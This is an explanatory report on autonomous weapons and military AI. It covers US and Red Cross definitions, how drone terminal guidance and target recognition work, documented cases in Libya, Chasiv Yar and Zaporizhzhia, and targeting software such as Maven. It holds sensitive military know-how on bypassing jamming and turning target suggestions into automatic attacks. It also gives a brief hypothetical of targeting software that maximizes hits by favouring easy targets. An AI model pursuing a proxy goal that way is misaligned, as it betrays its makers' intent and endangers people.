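# Autonomous Weapons and Military AI in Use Today, and Whether They Bear on Existential Risk from AI

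## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what counts as an existential risk

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Navies and air-defense units have used simple ones for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. The war in Ukraine has pushed armies to automate much more, including steering drones, recognizing vehicles in video and drawing up target lists. Over the same years, many AI researchers have warned that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct or permanently leave it without a say in its own future. People often discuss the two subjects together, probably because most people already picture an armed robot when they think of AI going wrong. Whether the subjects are related depends a lot on how the terms are defined.

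According to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul*, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and people routinely mix up its narrower categories. The Pentagon uses "autonomous" loosely. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command whose approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). "Unmanned" only means nobody is on board. A drone that a pilot steers by video link from takeoff to impact is unmanned but has almost no autonomy.

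Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted US policy on these weapons, offered a better starting point on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020). He describes autonomy as the amount of freedom people give a machine for some task, in some environment, for some period of time, rather than as a technology. A thermostat has a little autonomy, since it turns the heating on and off within limits that a person set. So asking whether a weapon is autonomous helps little unless we also ask at which task.

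### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the series of tasks that lead up to and follow a strike. US forces usually divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Image-recognition software can help someone find the gun by flagging the few frames that might show a barrel in hours of surveillance-drone footage of woodland. The next step, fixing, means identifying the gun and establishing exactly where it is. Software can compare its shape, heat or radio emissions with a library of known equipment and compute its coordinates. Tracking keeps those coordinates current if the gun moves, and machines have done this for a long time.

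Most of the judgment occurs in the targeting step, which covers whether to attack, with which weapon and when, and whether the farmhouse next door makes the attack unlawful. Software can rank possible targets, match each one to an available weapon and estimate the damage. If it does no more than this and gives the results to a person, it is a decision-support system. Engaging means launching the weapon and bringing it to the target. Onboard software can fly the whole route or only the last stretch (terminal guidance). Assessing means comparing images from before and after the strike to decide whether to strike the gun again.

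Software can therefore do part of every step and all of several. But an army could automate five of the six steps and still not have an autonomous weapon as most governments understand the term. Under the US rulebook, a weapon is still "semi-autonomous" if the machine acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets, cues them to the operator, prioritizes the selected ones, times the shot, and homes in at the end, as long as an operator keeps control over the decision to select the target. That decision can be the only human act in a long automated sequence.

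### In, on and out of the loop

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, equates this with having a human "in the loop". A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the human is "on the loop". With a fully autonomous weapon, the human is "out of the loop" and nobody can intervene after activation.

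If the operator falls asleep, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks no new targets, but a supervised one keeps attacking. An operator's control over a supervised weapon therefore depends on the time available to intervene and on any radio link the weapon relies on. A sailor watching a gun that fires at incoming missiles has only seconds to stop it, and if an enemy jams the link to a supervised drone, its operator can no longer intervene. Even when an operator is "out of the loop" in this way, people still design the weapon, choose the area and launch it.

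### The Pentagon's rules

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the department first issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone activates it, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes supervised weapons as a subtype. The 2012 version used "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human". The new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the deletion changed less than it might seem.

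The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that "appropriate" is a flexible term. The procedural requirements are firmer. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels, joined by the under secretary for research on the first and the under secretary for acquisition on the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it can't, it will break off or go back to an operator for instructions.

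This review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that fire only at objects, not people, to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, or systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials had repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through it. The 2023 rewrite lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

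The directive does not apply to "cyberspace capabilities", autonomous or otherwise. This exclusion matters a great deal for any discussion of existential risk, because the best-known policy on autonomous weapons would not cover an AI agent that a state built to break into foreign networks by itself.

In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a new review every year. The deadline was in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but as of early December the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel approved some by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), and Price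 (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, reported in late October that lawmakers were considering at least some safeguards.

### The Red Cross definition, and five hard cases

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The main alternative to the Pentagon's comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organization that promotes the laws of war. Its 2021 position describes autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalized "target profile". The user therefore does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. Although the two definitions are worded almost identically, the Red Cross test depends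 more on what the user knew when activating the weapon, while the Pentagon's is mostly about what the machine can do without its operator.

The two definitions treat landmines differently. The Red Cross counts a landmine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. The mine's target profile is a weight on a pressure plate, and whoever buries it doesn't know who will step there or when. The Pentagon's directive explicitly excludes mines, so the Pentagon doesn't have to decide whether a pressure plate "selects" a target. The Red Cross doesn't require a weapon to be intelligent, which seems right, because even a very simple device can take the choice of victim out of human hands.

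When a pilot fires a heat-seeking missile at a chosen enemy aircraft, the missile's seeker locks onto the aircraft's exhaust and the missile follows it. The Pentagon classes this missile as semi-autonomous, and the Red Cross does not count it as autonomous. But some homing missiles lock on only after launch, when the seeker starts scanning a patch of sky. The Pentagon still classes these as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the only aircraft in that patch are the ones they selected. The label depends as much on how the crew uses the missile as on the hardware. It would no longer be justified if the crew fired the same missile into a busy sky in the hope of hitting something.

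A loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it. One kind homes in on radar signals. Its operators know that they want to destroy air-defense radars of a certain type, but they may not know how many there are or which one will switch on first. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of tanks can count as a target that an operator has selected, but a type of tank cannot. "Any radar of this model in this district" is a type. The munition is autonomous under both definitions, and it would need the full Pentagon review because it attacks instead of defending. If the crew had already located one radar and sent the munition after that one alone, it would be semi-autonomous.

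A drone that locks onto a target its pilot picked is also semi-autonomous. The pilot marks a truck on the screen, and terminal guidance software keeps the drone on course for the last few hundred meters, where jamming often cuts the video link. The drone is harder to classify if the truck disappears behind smoke and the software picks up a different one. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is *intended* to do, so a drone with good enough recognition software could fit both definitions. An investigator with only the wreckage might never establish which truck the pilot had marked.

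A target list that an officer approves in seconds need not involve an autonomous weapon. The directive does not cover the software that wrote the list, because that software is not a weapon, and the bomb flies to coordinates that a person approved. The Red Cross definition hardly applies either, because a human formally chose every target, though the officer may have done no more than agree with the software. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled targeting, because the software shortens the time in which anyone could intervene. One proposal, in *Defining Autonomy* from the Washington think tank CSIS, is to treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the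 gap, but it would also cover a great deal of ordinary staff software. Both standard definitions depend on whether a person made the choice, not on how much thought went into it. A munition with no human in the loop, sent into an empty stretch of sea after careful planning, may well involve more human judgment than an approved list.

### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

A catastrophic risk is a risk of enormous loss of life or damage from which humanity could recover. An existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought into use in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the people then alive, but it was not an existential catastrophe because humanity recovered. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might count as existential even if it killed relatively few people.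 A swarm of drones that wiped out a city would not meet the definition.

Something can fall short of that threshold and still matter. A risk factor would not itself cause a catastrophe but makes one more likely or worse. Toby Ord, another philosopher, gave the idea a simple formula in *The Precipice* (2020). Let X be an existential catastrophe within some period, and f the level of the factor. The factor's contribution is then

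Pr(X | f at its present level) − Pr(X | f at its lowest possible level).

Ord's leading example is war between great powers. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of existential catastrophe this century is 10 percent as things stand, and would be 9 percent in a world certain to avoid such a war. The prospect of war would then contribute one percentage point. Nobody can observe either probability, so we can't use the formula to settle arguments about military AI, but it does define the relevant comparison, which is between our world and one that lacks the weapons but is otherwise as similar as possible.

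The remaining two terms come from AI safety. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. For example, targeting software is misaligned if its makers trained it to maximize confirmed hits and it therefore favors easy targets over important ones, even if it identifies them all correctly. Misalignment differs from a plain mistake, such as identifying a school bus as a troop carrier. It also differs from misuse, in which the system does what its user wants but the user wants something harmful, as when a drone army massacres protesters on a dictator's orders.

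Loss of control usually means AI systems operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) surveyed how researchers, companies and governments use the phrase and found that most never define control. Many have in mind a takeover by a capable and misaligned system. Chin and colleagues propose a broader definition, in which being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and can lose it to AI far less capable than a human. A government would have lost control if its automated defenses drew it into a war it didn't want, even if every missile worked as designed.

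The broad reading is useful for thinking about war, but it blurs an important difference. An operator who can't recall a jammed drone has, in a sense, lost control of it until the battery runs out. The worry about advanced AI concerns systems that could keep going, resist correction and leave people no later chance to fix the problem. The White House memorandum has near-equivalents for both ideas. It uses "steerability" for shaping a system's internal behavior toward objectives, and "controllability" for the ability to monitor and correct the system. An autonomous weapon can have a high degree of both, since people deliberately gave it limited autonomy.

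The link between today's military AI and existential risk involves three separate questions. Could these weapons cause an existential catastrophe themselves? Could they be a risk factor, making one more likely by some other route? And can we learn anything about AI that escapes human control from experience with these weapons, including their failures and the attempts to regulate them? Answering one question settles little about the others. For example, a weapon far too limited to threaten humanity could still help start a war between nuclear powers, and even if it added no risk, its use could still provide good evidence about how well people supervise machines.

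## Weapons in use that choose or follow targets by themselves

### Automatic defenses of ships and bases

The autonomous weapons that have been in use longest protect warships. The US Navy deployed the Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun, in 1980, and many navies now have similar weapons. The Phalanx is designed to shoot down anti-ship missiles that have got past every other defense. A missile flying just above the waves comes over a ship's horizon perhaps 25 kilometers away. At 300 meters per second, a little under the speed of sound, it reaches the ship in less than a minute and a half. It crosses the last kilometer or two, where the gun can hit it, in a few seconds. Sailors can't reliably spot the missile, identify it and aim in that time.

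The Phalanx carries out most of the kill chain alone. One radar searches the sky around the ship, and a computer checks the speed and course of each object the radar detects. If an object is fast enough to be a missile and is closing on the ship, a second radar tracks it and the gun fires. The second radar also tracks the outgoing bullets, so the computer can correct the aim during the burst. Sailors decide when to switch on the automatic mode and can stop the gun from firing, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. Armies use land versions to shoot down rockets and mortar shells over their bases. The Patriot air-defense missile system also has an automatic mode.

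None of this requires much intelligence. A few measurements, such as speed and course, are enough to identify a missile, because almost nothing else at sea flies that fast and straight at a ship. The method fails when something friendly has similar measurements, and automatic air defenses have shot down friendly aircraft.

### Munitions that hunt radars

The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, is the best-known autonomous weapon built to attack. It is a radar-homing loitering munition, a small propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead. Its crew launches it from a truck toward an area where they expect enemy air defenses, and where it circles. A receiver in the nose picks up radar signals, and the onboard computer compares them with a library of enemy radar types. When one matches, the Harpy dives at the source. If the radar goes silent during the dive, the Harpy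 can pull up and resume circling. It needs no link to an operator, and nobody approves the individual attack.

Several countries, including China, bought Harpys in the 1990s, and a Harpy can navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts, nevertheless concludes that no weapon yet does all four. The interviewees seem to have had in mind a cheap weapon that can do this to a target that doesn't emit an identifying signal. A radar can be identified by its transmissions, but software can recognize a parked truck only by its appearance, and until recently no computer cheap enough to be destroyed with the weapon could do that.

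### How terminal guidance works on a small drone

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers into its target by live video. Its weak point is the radio link. Russian units surround valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out control signals within about 200 to 300 meters, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers. Larger jammers reach much farther, and Ukrainian jammers disrupt Ukrainian drones as well. Even without jamming, a hill or building can block the signal as the drone descends. The link also has a delay of two to three seconds, during which a truck moving at 60 kilometers per hour travels 33 to 50 meters.

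Fiber-optic cable is one way around the jamming, and Russia was the first to use it at scale. The drone unspools the cable behind it, which limits where it can go. Terminal guidance needs no cable because the drone flies the last stretch without a pilot. The hardware for this is a camera and a small computer board that fits between the rails holding the drone's front camera. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module cost around $50 to $100. By August 2026 the cheapest version sold for $150, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026).

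CSIS describes an attack with the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems. The pilot enters a PIN code, which prevents anyone who captures the drone from using its targeting, then flies toward the front by video. An on-screen readout compares the control signal with background noise. When jamming pushes the reading to around zero, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction while the drone crosses the jammed zone. On the far side, the pilot searches for a target, confirms it by eye and triggers the lock.

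From then on, the onboard computer flies the drone. On The Fourth Law's module, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm finds the target again in each new video frame, while another works out how to fly the drone toward it. A separate neural network, software trained on example images, keeps redrawing the target's outline as the vehicle moves. If the truck drifts left in the picture, the drone steers left. With the VGI-9, the pilot can nudge the drone toward thinner armor while there is still a signal, and the drone continues on its own if the signal is lost. At 100 kilometers per hour, the last 300 meters take about 11 seconds.

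A person has chosen the target, so this is a semi-autonomous weapon. But the software can now recognize and lock onto a target from an average of 1 kilometer away in combat, and up to 2 kilometers in good conditions, compared with about 300 meters before. An earlier lock leaves more time for a civilian car to pull up alongside the truck after the pilot can no longer call the drone off.

Some modules also suggest targets. The ZIR kit, a module the size of a bar of soap, recognizes infantry, trucks, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Recognition software typically draws a box around each object it detects and adds a label and a confidence score. In a semi-autonomous drone, the pilot picks one of these boxes as the target. To make the drone autonomous, a programmer can replace the pilot's choice with a rule, such as "attack the highest-scoring tank in this zone". ZIR's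 developers told CSIS they were working toward a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself within a set area. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had this ability but were not using it widely.

Such a rule is easy to write, but it is hard to trust when few of the vehicles in view are hostile. In a made-up example, a drone flies over 100 vehicles, 5 of them the enemy's. Its software recognizes 90 percent of the enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. On average it will flag 4.5 enemy vehicles and 4.75 others, so more than half of its candidate targets will be wrong. A pilot who glances at the picture can remove many of those errors. The same software would do far better over a part of the front where every vehicle is hostile, which is presumably where an army would first let it choose targets without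 a pilot.

An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed tanks that people could spot, although developers had plenty of tank footage to train on. A network trained on summer images can make mistakes in snow. A distant vehicle may occupy only a few pixels, and most armies don't want to pay for a better camera on a drone that will be destroyed when it strikes. Soldiers are harder to tell apart than vehicles. DevDroid, a Ukrainian firm, makes a remotely controlled machine gun that detects and tracks people automatically. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, one of its staff explained that the firm left out automatic firing because Ukrainian and Russian soldiers may wear the same uniform.

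CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images because these models run fast on cheap chips and are easy to retrain. A model like this can only find vehicles in pictures.

Larger drones can be autonomous in a different part of the flight from FPV drones with terminal guidance, which steer themselves at the end. Ukraine's Lyutyi, which flies more than 1,000 kilometers to strike Russian oil refineries, can cover parts of its route without satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored images. When CSIS studied it, a person still flew most of the final approach.

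### How many drones have it, and how much it helps

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which have attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front since the spring. Ukrainian factories make millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones each year. There seems to be no public figure for how many have terminal guidance.

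*Smart weapons*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, reports that the country's forces use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets, and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI center, gave The Strategist the same totals in August 2026. The 70 systems are products, each of which may exist in a handful of copies or tens of thousands, and the ministry's description covers navigation and recognition as well as terminal guidance. The count is therefore a better guide to the number of suppliers than to the number of autonomous weapons. The ministry wants every drone on the front line to have AI and computer vision, and says that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement.

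The best-known figures on effectiveness come from CSIS, which reports that terminal guidance and related navigation software raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. An attacker needs about eight drones on average for one successful strike at a 12 percent success rate, compared with one or two at 75 percent. This is consistent with what Ukrainians told CSIS, that one or two drones could now do what had previously taken eight or nine.

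I would not lean on the numbers too heavily, though.

CSIS's figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom had a commercial interest, and there was no control group. CSIS says strikes became "three to four times" more likely to succeed, but this matches only the most cautious reading of its own ranges, since going from 15 to 75 percent is a fivefold gain. Highly skilled operators would gain less, roughly 1.4 to 2.7 times, because they already succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time without help. A strike counts as a success if it lands within a reasonable distance of the target, which may only disable a tank. The Fourth Law's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told The Strategist that the industry still needs standard benchmarks for how these drones perform in battle.

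Russia publishes less, so most of what outsiders know comes from Ukrainians who take apart the Russian weapons that land in Ukraine. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist, reported that new versions of Russia's Geran and Molniya attack drones recognize targets and guide themselves at the end of their flight, and that Russia already uses them extensively. He had earlier shown the BBC an intercepted drone that neither sent nor received signals and could, he said, find and attack targets by itself. However, Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies the Russian military at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that an operator still picks the target and the drone is increasingly able to pursue it. Both accounts could be right, since Russia uses many types of drone and keeps changing them.

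### What would show that a weapon chose its own target

To show that a drone chose its own target, investigators have to rule out two ordinary explanations. Someone may have entered the target's coordinates before launch, as crews have done with cruise missiles for decades, or a pilot may have locked the drone onto its target just before the radio link failed. All of these attacks look alike from the ground. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, makes this point and adds that a manufacturer's claims about artificial intelligence are also poor evidence.

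Wreckage can help show how a drone found its target. If the drone has no antenna and nearby receivers picked up no transmissions, no pilot was steering it, but it could still have flown to fixed coordinates. A camera and a powerful computer suggest machine vision, though the drone may have used them only to navigate by landmarks. The software is more revealing. A list of object types with an instruction to attack them shows that the drone was capable of choosing targets, and the mission file may show whether its crew gave it a point to fly to or an area to search.

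The best evidence that the drone actually chose its target would be a stored flight log listing the objects the software detected, their scores and the one it steered toward. Film of the attack could also show this if the drone turned to hit a vehicle that arrived after launch, because nobody could have entered that vehicle's position in advance. Without a log or such film, investigators can look for orders or testimony from the people who launched the drone.

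The drone's explosion destroys most of this evidence. A weapon without a data link also leaves no video feed or operator log, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out. The best evidence investigators can hope for is often a drone from the same salvo that failed to explode.

### Libya, 2020

The claim that a machine chose to attack people in Libya rests mainly on one paragraph in a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. The paragraph concerns fighting around Tripoli between forces of the UN-recognized government and those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* dates the attacks to March 2020. The panel wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter munition, as one of the drones,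 and described it as a lethal autonomous weapon programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

The panel's wording supports a weaker claim than the headlines made. The full passage, reprinted in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the attackers as unmanned combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons, so the panel did not commit to either. "Remotely engaged" fits an attack by a remote pilot at least as well as one by an autonomous weapon. "Programmed to attack" describes the Kargu-2's capability rather than a specific attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

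Turkish officials denied the story. The chief executive of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, insisted that an operator has to press a button, according to the EurAsian Times. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes the Turkish defense official Ismail Demir as saying that Turkey had the technology to field an autonomous version but that people controlled the flight to the target. Both men had obvious reasons to deny it. But the panel's sources were anonymous, and nobody has published a flight log, the drone's software or the name of a victim. There is fair evidence that Libyan forces had a weapon capable of choosing targets, but only weak evidence that it ever chose one there.

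### Chasiv Yar, 2024

The Ukrainian case became public on June 10, 2026, about two years after it happened. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to *New Scientist* at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. By his account, ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Chasiv Yar and Bakhmut in "Terminator mode", with no link to an operator and no video sent back, and attacked whatever their software recognized. Piloted drones inspected the area afterward, and the team concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

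Unlike the UN panel, Kokhanovskyy described a deliberate autonomous attack by his own side. The admission was awkward for Ukraine, which bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. But he has a commercial interest, since he sells drones. According to Small Wars Journal, he wants the ban changed and is building an autonomous battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step.

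Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and nobody has released footage, wreckage or the name of the unit involved. That the test killed anyone is also an inference. A later flight can film bodies and a burned-out truck, but Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, and without footage from just before the attack it would be hard to rule out artillery or an ordinary FPV drone. The story is plausible, because the technology existed by then and the task was simple, but it depends on the account of one man who has a stake in it.

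One academic who spoke to *New Scientist* inferred that the test had shown that drones work better with humans in the loop. Ukraine apparently ran the test only once, which poor results or the ban would explain equally well.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On July 6, 2026, a drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. *The New York Times* reported on August 24 that the drone was a Russian Molniya with an experimental AI targeting system. Its sources were Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from this and other Molniyas that struck the city.

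According to The Insider's summary of the investigation, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to a particular gas station. Near the end of the flight, software reportedly trained to recognize propane tanks chose the final target. The drone then failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there.

The physical evidence is much better than in the other two cases. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary, lists it. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Some of the AI-equipped drones failed to explode and survived largely intact. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two of these, each containing a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robotics that costs a few hundred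 dollars. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs. The Russians had not encrypted the computer's contents, so Ukrainian experts could examine stored terrain images and code indicating which kinds of objects the drone would recognize and attack.

Together these findings rule out a pilot and make fixed coordinates an unlikely explanation. However, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the *Times* article, so how it worked is partly inferred from nearby drones. The people who read the code work for a country at war with Russia. No published log shows the software detecting a propane tank on July 6. The drone's type is not conclusive either, because Beskrestnov has described other Molniyas that use radio relays between drones. Overall, there is strong evidence that Russia launched drones able to select a final target without an operator, and moderately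 strong evidence that one of them killed these three people.

Whether the Molniya was an autonomous weapon depends partly on the definition. Its software chose a propane tank to attack at a gas station that people had selected. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the propane tanks at that station might count as a target the operators had selected, in which case Russia could call the drone semi-autonomous. That argument fails if the drone would have attacked any propane tank it came across on the way. Under the Red Cross test, the drone likely counts as autonomous, since the operators knew the place but probably not the exact object it would attack.

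The three people died because a drone carrying explosives flew badly in a city. The software had not selected them, and the drone did not hit the tank that was apparently its target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths, which is a more careful claim than saying an AI decided to kill them.

Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July that Ukrainian forces were also testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. As of late August, no deaths had been reported from attacks by these systems.

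### What American and Chinese forces have

The United States pioneered automatic ship defenses, but it has moved more slowly with small autonomous drones. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon had reportedly received hundreds by the deadline. In December 2025 the US command for the Middle East announced a squadron of LUCAS drones, which are inexpensive one-way attack aircraft modeled on Iran's Shahed. Officials describe LUCAS as autonomous, but the Pentagon uses that word loosely, and it may mean only that the drone can fly a route by itself.

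Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that American drones still need a lot of pilot involvement. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces and the defense industry. Some of the barriers to adopting AI are technical, but others come from decades of military superiority, which have left the services with settled habits, slow procurement and a weakened industrial base. Testing and oversight also slow adoption, but Steckler recommends keeping but modernizing them because soldiers won't use weapons they don't trust.

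Slow procurement left the American company Skydio with a reconnaissance drone, the X2, that Russian jamming defeated in Ukraine. Skydio had designed the X2 around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and faced little jamming, and the drone used fixed radio frequencies. Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while they developed a successor, the X10D, which can resist jamming and navigate without GPS. The US military itself has had no comparable test against an enemy that changes its jamming every few weeks.

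Chinese forces are harder to assess. China's warships carry automatic close-in guns, and its arms industry has exhibited a munition that closely resembles the Harpy. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the military displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, underwater drones and four-legged robots. Outsiders can't tell from a parade how many of these systems troops have received or what the software can do. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have no wreckage to examine. The best available evidence about its autonomous weapons is therefore weaker than the evidence from Zaporizhzhia.

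The lack of combat probably slows China as well. Ukraine's defense ministry lets companies train drone software on 5 million labeled frames from the battlefield, and China has no comparable data from a war of its own. China's advantage is in manufacturing. Steckler found that the United States needs alternatives to Chinese components to mass-produce autonomous drones, and that those alternatives don't yet exist. Steckler thinks a total war with a comparable power would lower most of the American barriers, because money and political will would suddenly be available. Even then, the factories needed to make those components would not be built in time.

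## AI that finds targets and advises commanders

The drones that hit Zaporizhzhia carried their targeting software, but most military AI runs in headquarters, where it searches images, radio intercepts and reports, and proposes targets to the people who decide what to strike. Steckler found that AI in the US forces consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Such a tool can affect far more strikes than the software on any one drone, because it can supply targets to an entire air force.

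### From sensor data to a proposed strike

Suppose a surveillance drone films an orchard for six hours. Image-recognition software searches the video and marks a shape under the trees as a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.82. The score reflects how closely the shape resembles the launchers in the training images, which isn't the same as an 82 percent chance that a launcher is there. Someone has also set a threshold, say 0.7, and the software hides anything that scores lower. Lowering the threshold would reveal more launchers, but the software would also mistake more harmless objects, such as tractors, for launchers.

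The software then looks for anything else recorded near the same spot, such as a radar return, a radio signal, a line in last month's patrol report or an entry in a database of buildings. A match makes the target look more credible, even if the database entry is ten years old.

An analyst looks at the picture and either discards the result or nominates it as a target. The software matches a nominated target to a weapon and estimates the damage. A lawyer may then review the file before a commander approves or rejects the strike.

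People therefore make decisions when they set the threshold, nominate the target and approve the attack. Public debate is mostly about the approval, but the commander sees only the targets that passed the earlier steps, usually in a file with coordinates already attached.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video automatically. Google was its first technology partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, Maven has two main parts. A set of algorithms, trained on drone video and other imagery, detects objects. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text in a single display.

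Maven reached American forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which Shabibi draws on. The US government keeps secret how many strikes Maven has aided since. One known case is the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. While most American sensors watched the compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

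The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the error was treating the vehicle as hostile, which a better detector would not have prevented.

Maven's main attraction is that it saves labor. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

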